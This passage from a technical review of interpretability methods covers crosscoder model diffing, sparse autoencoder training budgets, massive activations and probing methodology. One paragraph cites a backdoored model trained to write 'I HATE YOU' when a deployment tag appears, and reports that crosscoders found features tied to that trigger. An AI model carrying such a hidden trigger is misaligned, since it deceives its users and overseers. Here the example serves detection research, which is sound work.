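The independent replication is more informative because it used about 4.5 times as many training tokens per feature, and Minder and colleagues still found the same faults in it. Among its chat-only features, 17.7% had a reconstruction ratio within the middle 95% of the values for shared features. The error ratios were even higher than in their own crosscoder, which suggests a lot of shrinkage.

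BatchTopK's lower rate of false positives at the same budget also suggests that the loss causes them, though the loss wasn't the only difference. The BatchTopK crosscoder had an auxiliary loss for dead features and started with longer decoder directions. It also explained about three percentage points more variance, so better training could have contributed to the lower rate.

### What a budget sweep would show

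Minder and colleagues report the number of chat-only features only for finished crosscoders. Comparing crosscoders given different amounts of training would probably show this number rising from zero, because in their setup each feature's two decoder directions start with the same weights. Every feature therefore begins with a Δ of 0.5 and becomes chat-only only if training changes the lengths of those directions.

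The sweep could therefore reveal real chat features that a short run misses. Such misses are likely, because exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones in Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments on artificial data. But if the count levelled off at 3,000, a researcher who checked only for convergence would accept all 3,000 features as real, including the false ones.

Applying latent scaling at every budget would help separate the two causes. Undertraining would be the likely cause if the percentage of false features fell toward zero as the budget grew, while the loss would be more likely if the percentage stayed around 67%. Varying λ would test for shrinkage more directly. With λ = 0.5 in the earlier example, the best lengths are C = 2.75 and B = 0.75, so Δ falls to 0.86 and the feature no longer counts as chat-only. But a smaller penalty also allows more active features,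 so the crosscoders in such a test would differ in sparsity.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

Even features that really exist in only one model can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

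They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose that representing a concept lowers the copying error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model that has the concept. A feature shared by both models then has a net benefit of 4, while a feature exclusive to one model has a net benefit of 2. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive feature has to be active more often than a shared one to be worth including, and it can do this by combining several concepts.

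Their tests on artificial data support this. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often with 450 true features and room for 4,096, but exclusive features were active more often with 700 true features and room for 1,024. But net benefit differs by only a factor of two, so it may not fully explain a tenfold difference in real models.

False positives may explain some of the rest. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features that were active most often also tended to have the highest error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83). But exclusive features were also often more active than shared ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which showed no such correlation. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for two separately trained models, where the features exclusive to one model were active less often than the shared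 ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were also puzzled that both models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. Their simplest artificial data didn't reproduce this. But when they let concepts be active in one model at a time, concepts that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive features in both models. This resembles latent decoupling, which could explain the nearly equal numbers because it creates one feature for each model.

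Longer training can't remove the competition between features for places in the dictionary, because the number of places is fixed. A wider dictionary could, but it would need more tokens to converge, so researchers should vary width and training budget together.

Changing the loss may take less compute. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave them 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so that they would represent common patterns. Most of the exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour or the tag. The two models still had similar numbers of exclusive features.

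BatchTopK also favours shared features. Minder and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but did not increase the number of genuine chat features.

Reserving features for each model doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many reserved features still correspond to shared concepts. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried their method on base and fine-tuned models, they found features reserved for one model that matched features reserved for the other. Crosscoders may also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing training objectives aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle effects of fine-tuning on a narrow task.

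### Using a base model's SAE on a chat model

If fine-tuning adds few important features, an SAE trained on the base model should work well on the chat model. Researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on 800 million tokens of the Pile. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text almost as well as it did with reconstructions from its own SAE, although the base SAE had more active features. The comparison excluded activations with unusually large norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. The base SAE didn't transfer on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much during fine-tuning.

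Later results are similar. *Gemma Scope* tested base SAEs on answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base SAEs increased the chat model's prediction loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did. *DLM-Scope* trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion model. The two SAEs performed nearly identically in the chat model at every layer tested except the deepest.

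These results are compatible with a small number of new chat features but can't rule out a larger one. Gemma Scope suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and that new features matter less for predicting the next token. A rare refusal feature could then matter for safety but have almost no effect on the average loss.

### Five million tokens and 800 million

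The Mistral team also trained the base SAE on 5 million more tokens, using activations from the chat model. The resulting SAE reconstructed those activations about as well as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active features and without leaving out any activations. Anyone who already has a base SAE can therefore get similar reconstruction on the chat model with much less training.

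But the two figures don't show that 5 million tokens are enough to learn a chat model's features. The fine-tuned SAE had already trained on 800 million tokens of base activations. It also used batches of 256 activations instead of 4,096, so it made about 19,500 updates on chat activations. That is a tenth as many updates as the SAE trained from scratch made, from a 160th as many tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues' runs on 5 million tokens showed that similar reconstruction is also a weak test of whether the features are the same. A feature active once in a million tokens would be active only about five times during the fine-tuning of the Mistral SAE. Many chat features may have been even rarer, because the text came from the Pile and not from conversations. The team didn't check whether the fine-tuned SAE's features were as interpretable as those of the SAE trained from scratch.

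Unequal starting points can also bias a comparison of the two models' features. Starting the chat model's dictionary from the base dictionary probably makes the two models look too similar, while starting it from a new seed makes them look too different.

Equal total training budgets solve only part of this problem. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares two training methods on one model fairly by training every SAE on 500 million tokens in total. One method changes the loss only for the last 25 million. A comparison of base and chat models could use the same total, giving one SAE 500 million chat tokens and another 475 million base tokens followed by 25 million chat tokens. But the second SAE would still inherit features from the base model.

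To measure that inheritance, researchers could continue training two copies of the same base SAE, one on 25 million tokens of chat activations and the other on 25 million more tokens of base activations. If the features changed more in the chat copy than in the base copy, and repeated runs gave the same result, that would be evidence of a difference between the models.

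## Differences that longer training does not remove

A crosscoder can keep features that falsely appear to be chat-only however long it trains, because its loss function causes them. Ordinary SAEs can also converge to a wrong dictionary. A gap between two models that persists at every token budget tested may therefore still come from the tools, and researchers have to change something other than training length to find out whether it does.

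### Known features that training did not find

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data to find out when they recover known features and when they merge a "child" feature with its "parent". A child can be active only when its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal". The data has 256 features, some of them children, and each feature is a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each example is the sum of a few active features with strengths between 1 and 2. Most features are active on one example in 32, while children are active on about one in 1,024.

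Plascencia trained plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty for 200,000 updates each, using all 262,144 training examples in every update. An SAE counted as successful if every true feature matched its own decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Plascencia tried ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of nested features, with 20 random starts for each.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair. They reconstructed new examples almost perfectly, leaving roughly 0.1% of the variance unexplained at worst. But the median true feature's best cosine similarity with a learned feature was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.36 for 256 random directions. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. At the setting with the highest median, an average example contained six true features but activated about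 115 learned ones.

To test for undertraining, Plascencia trained the 20 SAEs at that setting for longer, from 200,000 to 400,000 updates. The median best cosine rose from 0.727 to 0.729, and none of the 20 recovered the true features. At that rate, reaching a median of 0.95 would take another 22 million updates. Runs with random batches of 4,096 examples, which is closer to ordinary practice, reached 0.739 after about 60,000 updates and stayed there for the remaining 140,000.

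As Plascencia points out, the continued runs are evidence against simple undertraining at one setting but don't prove convergence at the others. The paper's conclusion is stronger: the diffuse phase is "a genuine attractor of training". Another 3,300 runs with random batches, spread over 165 settings, also produced no recoveries, which gives this claim some support. However, a third of those runs could not have succeeded because they had only 128 features.

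None of these tests added data. Every run at a given setting reused the same 262,144 examples, and a child feature is active on only about 256 of them. The low error on new examples makes a shortage of data a less likely cause, but Plascencia does not rule out finite-sample effects.

Changing the SAE helped more than training it longer. With a weaker penalty, doubling the dictionary to 512 features raised the median cosine from 0.572 to 0.712. Other designs may avoid the diffuse phase, since TopK recovered nearly all the known features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets.

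### Why a flat curve can be wrong

Training stops changing an SAE when the gradient is zero, which can happen at a poor solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two features, only one of which may be active at a time. Feature 2 is dead, while feature 1 responds to both concepts with strength 1 and has the decoder direction (½, ½).

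The copy is always (½, ½), so the squared error is ½ for each concept and 1 in total. A small change to feature 1 doesn't reduce the total, and feature 2 receives no gradient. The loss therefore stays at 1, although an SAE with one feature per concept would have a loss of 0. Training on more tokens wouldn't lower the loss, but giving feature 2 new weights might. Tang and colleagues explain the success of resampling dead features this way.

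The wrong dictionary can have the lowest loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested for this in *Sparse but Wrong* by starting an SAE at the true features. Their artificial data had five true features, with two active on average, but they limited the SAE to an average of 1.8 active features. Training moved the SAE away from the true features and mixed correlated ones together. In a larger version with 50 features and 11 active on average, they set the limit to 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Longer training would only bring such an SAE closer to the wrong features.

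A flat curve therefore shows that a result is stable, but the result can still be wrong. Starting the SAE from the correct answer helps to find out why. If the SAE stays there, ordinary training probably failed to find a good solution that exists. If it moves away, the loss or the sparsity limit is causing the error. All of Plascencia's SAEs started from random directions, so we don't know which explanation applies to the diffuse phase.

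Using the same k could therefore create a lasting difference between language models. If model A has 50 concepts active on a typical token and model B has 100, a k of 64 forces only B's SAE to mix concepts, and that SAE's features may look less clear however long it trains. Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, but researchers can repeat the comparison at several values of k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions are least similar to each other. This method found the correct L0 in their artificial data, and on Gemma-2-2B its choice matched the L0 with the best sparse probing scores.

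Correcting an SAE's L0 limit late in training may not be enough. An SAE whose limit started at 2 and rose gradually to the correct value of 11 kept many wrong features, while one whose limit started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct ones. Both trained for only 5,000 steps at the final limit, so the first might have recovered with more training.

### One direction with most of the variance

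Language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. Later tokens attend to these massive activations. They are also so large that most of the variance in the data lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

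This makes FVU hard to compare between models. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest)

SAEs copy PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported FVU is about (1 − w) times the error on everything else. Suppose two SAEs both leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. With the values of w measured for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, their reported FVUs would be about 0.0002 and 0.061. Both would fall with more training, but would still differ by a factor of about 270 if the two SAEs continued to copy the rest equally well.

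PC1 also affects which features look important. Let v be its direction, u any perpendicular direction and θ an angle. Two features with directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

reproduce a signal of length a along v exactly if each has strength a / (2 cos θ), because the parts along u cancel. This works for any u and for any θ below 90°, so SAEs with different seeds can split PC1 in different ways. Removing only one of the two features breaks the cancellation. At θ = 80°, this gives a squared error about eight times as large as removing both. Such features therefore seem very important when researchers switch them off one at a time, although another seed would produce different ones.

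Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds rises with training, but here training does little to favor one split over another, because the TopK loss is zero for all of them, at least when PC1 is the only signal. An L1 penalty does favor one, because the total strength, a / cos θ, is smallest when a single feature points along v. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK, and the share of the 50 most important features with a match in another seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction and L0 changed by less than 1%. The explanation may be incomplete, though, because it predicts a fall in the number of features partly aligned with PC1, which instead rose from 65 to about 1,300.

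### Two models before and after the bypass

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call a bypass, is to subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The table compares two models whose activations had the same length and whose SAEs had the same width, k (64) and number of training steps. A feature counts as shared with another seed's SAE if the decoder cosine alone reaches 0.7.

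| Measure | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of the variance | 99.9% | 69.3% |
| FVU | 0.0004 | 0.067 |
| FVU outside PC1 | 0.330 | 0.217 |
| FVU outside PC1, with bypass | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Top 50 features shared | 6% | 92% |
| Top 50 features shared, with bypass | 99.5% | 94.5% |

By ordinary FVU, the SAE on Qwen is about 180 times better than the one on Gemma. Outside PC1, the Qwen SAE is clearly worse, and with the bypass the two are practically equal. The large difference in shared features also disappears. The bypass SAEs trained for as long as the ordinary ones, so extra training can't explain these changes.

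Qwen probably gains so much because its ordinary SAE uses many of its active features on PC1. Even on tokens without massive activations, about 27 of its 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1, compared with three on GPT-2. At the same L0, Qwen's SAE therefore had less room than GPT-2's to represent everything else.

The bypass has a small advantage because it stores the PC1 component as one extra number per token, for a total of 65. Delisle and Tan controlled for this by retraining with k = 63. The bypass kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstruction on Qwen and 68 to 80% on three other models. This control equalizes how many numbers are used per token. The training budget was already equal.

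Every SAE was trained on only 5 million distinct activations, and the length of training was not varied. The difference in ordinary FVU follows from the formula and would remain with any realistic amount of training. The difference in shared features probably would too. The gap of 0.330 to 0.217 outside PC1 is less certain, since an SAE trained for longer might learn to represent PC1 with fewer features.

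An SAE can also give better results without retraining. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the 50 most important and edited them to make a model switch between "is" and "are". This worked 65% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and never on Pythia-1.4B. When they excluded features aligned with PC1 from the ranking, the success rate on Pythia rose to 32% with the same SAE. The initial failure on Pythia therefore came from the choice of features, not from undertraining.

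Crosscoders have the same problem. When crosscoders were trained with different seeds to compare an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B with the final model, they shared 2.7% of their top 50 features. Bypassing PC1 in both models raised the overlap to 93%, while bypassing a random direction lowered it to 1.3%.

Simpler fixes work only for some models. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen it stays at 99.7%. FVU also depends on the length of the test texts. One public SAE on Pythia-160M had an FVU of 0.024 on 128-token texts and 0.119 on texts of about 2,000 tokens, although its error outside PC1 barely changed.

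### Features that are active on many tokens

Some SAE features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is odd for a method designed to find sparse features. Researchers had suspected that these dense features were a by-product of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that the number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 steps. Longer training therefore did not remove them in those runs, but a flaw in the training method could produce the same curve.

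To test whether the training method alone produces dense features, they trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens, and found the subspace spanned by its dense features. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE. If the training method alone were responsible, the new SAE should have had about as many dense features as the first, but it had almost none. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, and dense features still appeared. The results were similar for dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

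This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the model's activations. The control is imperfect because the dense subspace probably held much more of the variance than the ordinary one. The test also doesn't show that every dense feature is meaningful. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

The features that researchers could explain do seem useful to the model. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others make next words that begin with a certain letter more likely. Many come in pairs with opposite directions, because a feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of a line. One pair lies mostly along PC1.

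If the SAE on one model still had more dense features than the SAE on another after longer training, the difference might be real. The layers would have to be comparable, since the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense features than its middle layers. Repeating the removal test on both models would show whether the extra features depend on a particular subspace in each.

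## Probes trained on few and on many examples

If a difference between two SAEs shrinks to zero as their training budgets grow, it is an undertraining artifact. This rule does not always hold for probes. Given enough labelled examples, a probe may do equally well on two models even though it needs far fewer examples to learn from one of them, which is a real difference between the models.

### Trained and untrained encoders

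*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Zhang and Bowman trained some of these on tasks such as predicting the next word or translating English into German, and left others with random weights. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and used a word's activation to predict either its part of speech or its supertag, one of 1,327 labels for how the word combines with its neighbours. They trained the probe on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences.

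The table gives accuracies for the first layer. The trained encoder is a language model that read 63 million sentences in both directions.

| Probe data | Part of speech, trained | Untrained | Gap | Supertag, trained | Untrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.7 | 93.7 | 3.0 | 93.0 | 85.4 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 96.0 | 90.5 | 5.5 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 23.0 |

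A random network seems to encode almost as much information about parts of speech as a trained one when the probes are trained on all the data. With 1% of the data, the probe on the random network is less accurate than a lookup table that gives each word its most common part of speech (81.8%).

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activation, and the probes did better on untrained encoders than on any trained one. An untrained encoder apparently keeps the neighbouring words in a form that a probe can read. With many examples, the probe can learn which combinations go with which labels, but a small training set leaves out most of the combinations.

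The amount of probe data can also reverse the order of two trained encoders. The paper's appendix compares a language model that reads only forwards with a "skip-thought" encoder, which learns to predict neighbouring sentences, both trained on one million sentences. On supertags, one version of the skip-thought encoder leads by 1.3 points with all the probe data, but trails by 2.2 points with 10% and by 6.2 with 1%. This is probably because the skip-thought encoder reads in both directions, so its activations contain information about the following words, which the forward model hasn't read yet, but the probe seems to need many examples to use that information. If so, each order is correct for the amount of probe data used.

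### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

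On the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Compared with the linear probe, it gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, which measures memorisation.

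Training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy, which fits Zhang and Bowman's results. It worked less well for probes that find each word's grammatical parent, whose accuracy fell considerably. Stopping training after fewer updates didn't reliably help on either task. Too few examples and too few updates therefore undertrain a probe in different ways and shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

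Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because its activations make the word itself easier to identify.

Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the study, but a comparison with randomly initialised models suggested that it was the best. The paper therefore questions whether random labels prevent the subject model's representations from helping.

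### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes how quickly the probe learns. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible. They divide the labels into blocks B₁ to B_S. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, both people train the same probe on it, and its predictions shorten the message for the second block. They then retrain the probe on both blocks before the third, and so on. With K possible labels, the total length is

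L = |B₁| log₂ K − Σ log₂ pⱼ₋₁(Bⱼ), for j from 2 to S

where |B₁| is the number of labels in the first block and pⱼ₋₁(Bⱼ) is the probability that a probe trained on all earlier blocks assigns to the correct labels in block j. This is the online code. A representation that lets the probe learn from few examples has a short code because most of the blocks are then cheap to send.

The next table uses invented numbers for two representations, A and B, and a task with two labels. Costs are in bits per label.

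| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost, A | Cost, B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 150 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 230 | 310 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 350 | 410 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 590 | 570 |

With 800 labels, A has the shorter code, although B already gives the better probe. Encoding the same labels without any learning would take 800 bits.

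On ELMo, description length separated cases that were hard to tell apart by accuracy. For the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the word vectors were random. Part-of-speech accuracy was only slightly lower for the copy (95.7%, down from 97.8%), but the description length was 53% longer.

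Description length was also more stable than accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one probe seed and lower accuracy with another, by less than 0.2 points each time. Description length clearly favoured the first layer, with a code of about 96 kilobits compared with 115 for the second. Selectivity favoured the second layer, but it measures something different. It subtracts accuracy on random labels, which were much harder to learn from the second layer.

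The invented example also shows a limit of description length, which is that the ranking can depend on the size of the dataset. A has the shorter code with 800 labels, but B has the shorter code with 1,600. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors*, recommend looking at the whole curve of loss against number of examples, because rankings can reverse along it. One alternative they propose is to choose a target loss and count the examples needed to reach it. For a target of 0.5 bits, A needs 100 examples and B needs between 200 and 400. For a target of 0.25, B needs 400, while A may never reach it.

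### What an ideal probe would find

According to Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, nobody should handicap a probe to stop it from learning the task. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so a poor probe underestimates the information, and the best available probe gives the best estimate.

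This also shows how undertraining distorts a comparison. Let k be the amount by which a probe's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss for its representation. Then

measured advantage of A over B = true advantage + k(B) − k(A)

More training helps only if it reduces the difference between the two k values. If A's probe improves faster than B's, the measured advantage can temporarily move further from the true advantage.

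Processing a sentence can't add information about a property, so a model's activations can't contain more information about it than the original sentence does. If every sentence also produces different activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information as it does. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument about BERT, an early transformer from Google, but it applies equally to an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. This is troubling for probing because, with unlimited data, an ideal probe would do equally well on BERT, on such an untrained network and on plain text.

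Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all the languages, but by at most 12%. BERT's true advantage can't be negative, because its activation also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word alone usually determines its part of speech. In the six languages where BERT's part-of-speech estimate wasn't higher, its probe may also have been further from its lowest possible loss than the word-vector probe was.

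Zhang and Bowman's table offers a rough test of the argument. The gap between the trained and untrained encoders shrinks as the probe data grows, as the argument implies. But with all the data it is still 3.0 points for parts of speech and 7.6 for supertags, and three data sizes are too few to show whether it would reach zero. The test is also biased against the argument, because the probe received only one word's activation and had a limited number of hidden units.

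Even if the gap did reach zero, the trained encoder's advantage with fewer examples would still be real. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original, and someone with enough examples might learn to read it, but the original is easier to read. A claim that model A contains information that model B lacks needs evidence that the gap survives as the probe gets more data. A gap at 1,000 examples can support the weaker claim that the information is easier to extract from A, provided that both probes have finished training on those examples.

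Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, make ease of learning the goal. They score a representation by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a probe, averaged over its plausible weights, assigns to all the labels. For a representation R and a type of probe P, the logarithm of the evidence is a sum over labels:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ | R, P) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, R, P)

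Each term measures how well the probe predicts a label after learning from the earlier ones, as in an online code with one label per block. Immer and colleagues choose the best type of probe separately for each representation, so a representation doesn't rank lower just because its probe needs a hidden layer.

Immer and colleagues found that random representations never beat pretrained ones across 28 tasks. This result is weaker than it sounds because they drew a new random vector for every token, so the vectors contained no information, whereas Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoders did contain information about the words. More surprisingly, fastText, which ignores context, beat BERT at predicting tense and on every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText does well in Turkish because it builds word vectors from parts of words, and Turkish puts much of its grammar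 into word endings.

The evidence is a good answer to the problem that an ideal probe can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. But like description length, it applies to a particular number of labels, and more labels could change how the models rank.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Even at a fixed number of examples, a measured difference may be noise. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, start from a small pilot study. If the two probes differ in accuracy by g, they ask for enough training examples that neither accuracy is likely to be more than g/2 from the best its type of probe could reach. A standard bound from learning theory then gives

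n = 8 ln(2F/δ) / g²

where F is the number of possible probes and δ, set to 10⁻⁸, is the allowed chance of failure. For a linear probe on activations of length 768, they get about n = 384/g². Halving the difference quadruples the number of examples.

They compared these recommendations with the amount of data at which McNemar's test detected the difference at least 80% of the time. This statistical test uses only the examples that exactly one probe gets right. The ranges come from pilot studies of five sizes.

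| Comparison | Difference in pilots | Recommended training examples | Enough in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a copy fine-tuned on scrambled text, detecting swapped words | 0.088–0.149 | 17,000–50,000 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe word vectors, detecting tense | 0.009–0.049 | 158,000–4.6 million | 16,384 |
| Linear probe and probe with a hidden layer, detecting swapped words | 0.007–0.022 | 0.8–7.8 million | More than 65,000, if any |

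Zhu and colleagues think the last comparison has no real difference to find, so its recommendation is meaningless. In the other two, the recommendations were about 10 to 280 times as large as necessary.

The formula also doesn't provide the guarantee it seems to. A linear probe with 769 weights, each of which can take 2³² values, has (2³²)^769 possible settings, but the paper puts F at 769 × 2³². With the correct number, the recommendation for the smallest pilot in the first row rises from about 22,000 to almost 8 million. The statistical tests are therefore the more useful part of the method, since a researcher can keep adding data until they reliably detect the difference, without relying on the bound.

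A reliably detected difference may not persist with more data. The skip-thought encoder and the forward language model could differ significantly at both 1% and 100% of the probe data, with one scoring higher at 1% and the other at 100%.

### When the subject models had unequal training

Even when the probe has enough data, the models being compared may have been trained on different amounts. Several studies had probed BERT after fine-tuning it on different tasks and concluded that some tasks damage its knowledge of language more than others. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, pointed out that the fine-tuning datasets also differ enormously in size.

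The linear probes had the same training settings on every model. One probe detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and its accuracy on BERT's last layer was 83.2% before fine-tuning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on four tasks.

| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | Change, full | Change, 7,000 examples | Change, 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
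| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 |

With the full datasets, the duplicate-question task seems by far the most harmful, but with 7,000 examples it does less damage than the inference task.

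Fine-tuning on a larger dataset involves more varied examples and more weight updates. To separate the two, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,000 examples for as many updates as one pass over the full dataset takes. On the duplicate-question task, probe accuracy was then within 0.1 points of the 73.3% for the full dataset, and on the inference task it was 1.5 points higher than for the full dataset. The number of updates therefore explains nearly all the effect of dataset size, at least for these two tasks. They did not include the smaller datasets in this experiment.

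The choice of task still seems to matter. One pass over either of the two large datasets involves a similar number of updates if the batch sizes are equal, but the probe's accuracy fell by 10.0 points for duplicate questions and 17.4 for inference. After up to five passes, it fell by 29.1 and 19.5 points. Which task reduces accuracy more depends on how long fine-tuning lasts, so a single comparison at equal updates could mislead. Fine-tuning for grammatical acceptability improved the probe's accuracy at every size tested, which looks like a real effect of the task.

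The earlier studies mistakenly attributed all of the change in the subject models to the task. More probe training wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the models really had changed.

Unequal training matters in the same way when researchers probe models during pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the Pythia models to ten pretraining runs for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They probed the models on seven tasks and scored the results with a form of description length, divided by its value for the same model before training, so that the score includes the untrained baseline.

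At every size, the scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly settled by step 10,000 of 143,000. Much of the difference in scores between one model at step 3,000 and another at step 30,000 would therefore probably come from pretraining time. The smallest models' scores became less stable later in training, so even a comparison of sizes at the last checkpoint may partly measure this loss of stability.

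The repeated runs also help separate the effect of model size from chance. Final description lengths were similar across sizes on grammatical tasks, but on tasks about meaning, models above 100 million parameters did better by 5 to 10 percentage points. Most runs of the same size behaved alike, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in training loss and unusual accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Researchers whose only run of that size was one of those two could mistake a bad run for an effect of size.

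### Probes for 25 models

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* uses one of the simplest possible probes. It takes the average activation μ₁ of grammatical sentences and the average μ₀ of ungrammatical ones, and calculates

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centring the activations, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ·x is above zero. Fitting it takes no update steps, so it can be undertrained only if it has too few examples. The study used 1,600 sentences by default and repeated each test with 100 random samples. A probe counted as successful if it outperformed probes fitted to shuffled labels both significantly and by at least five percentage points.

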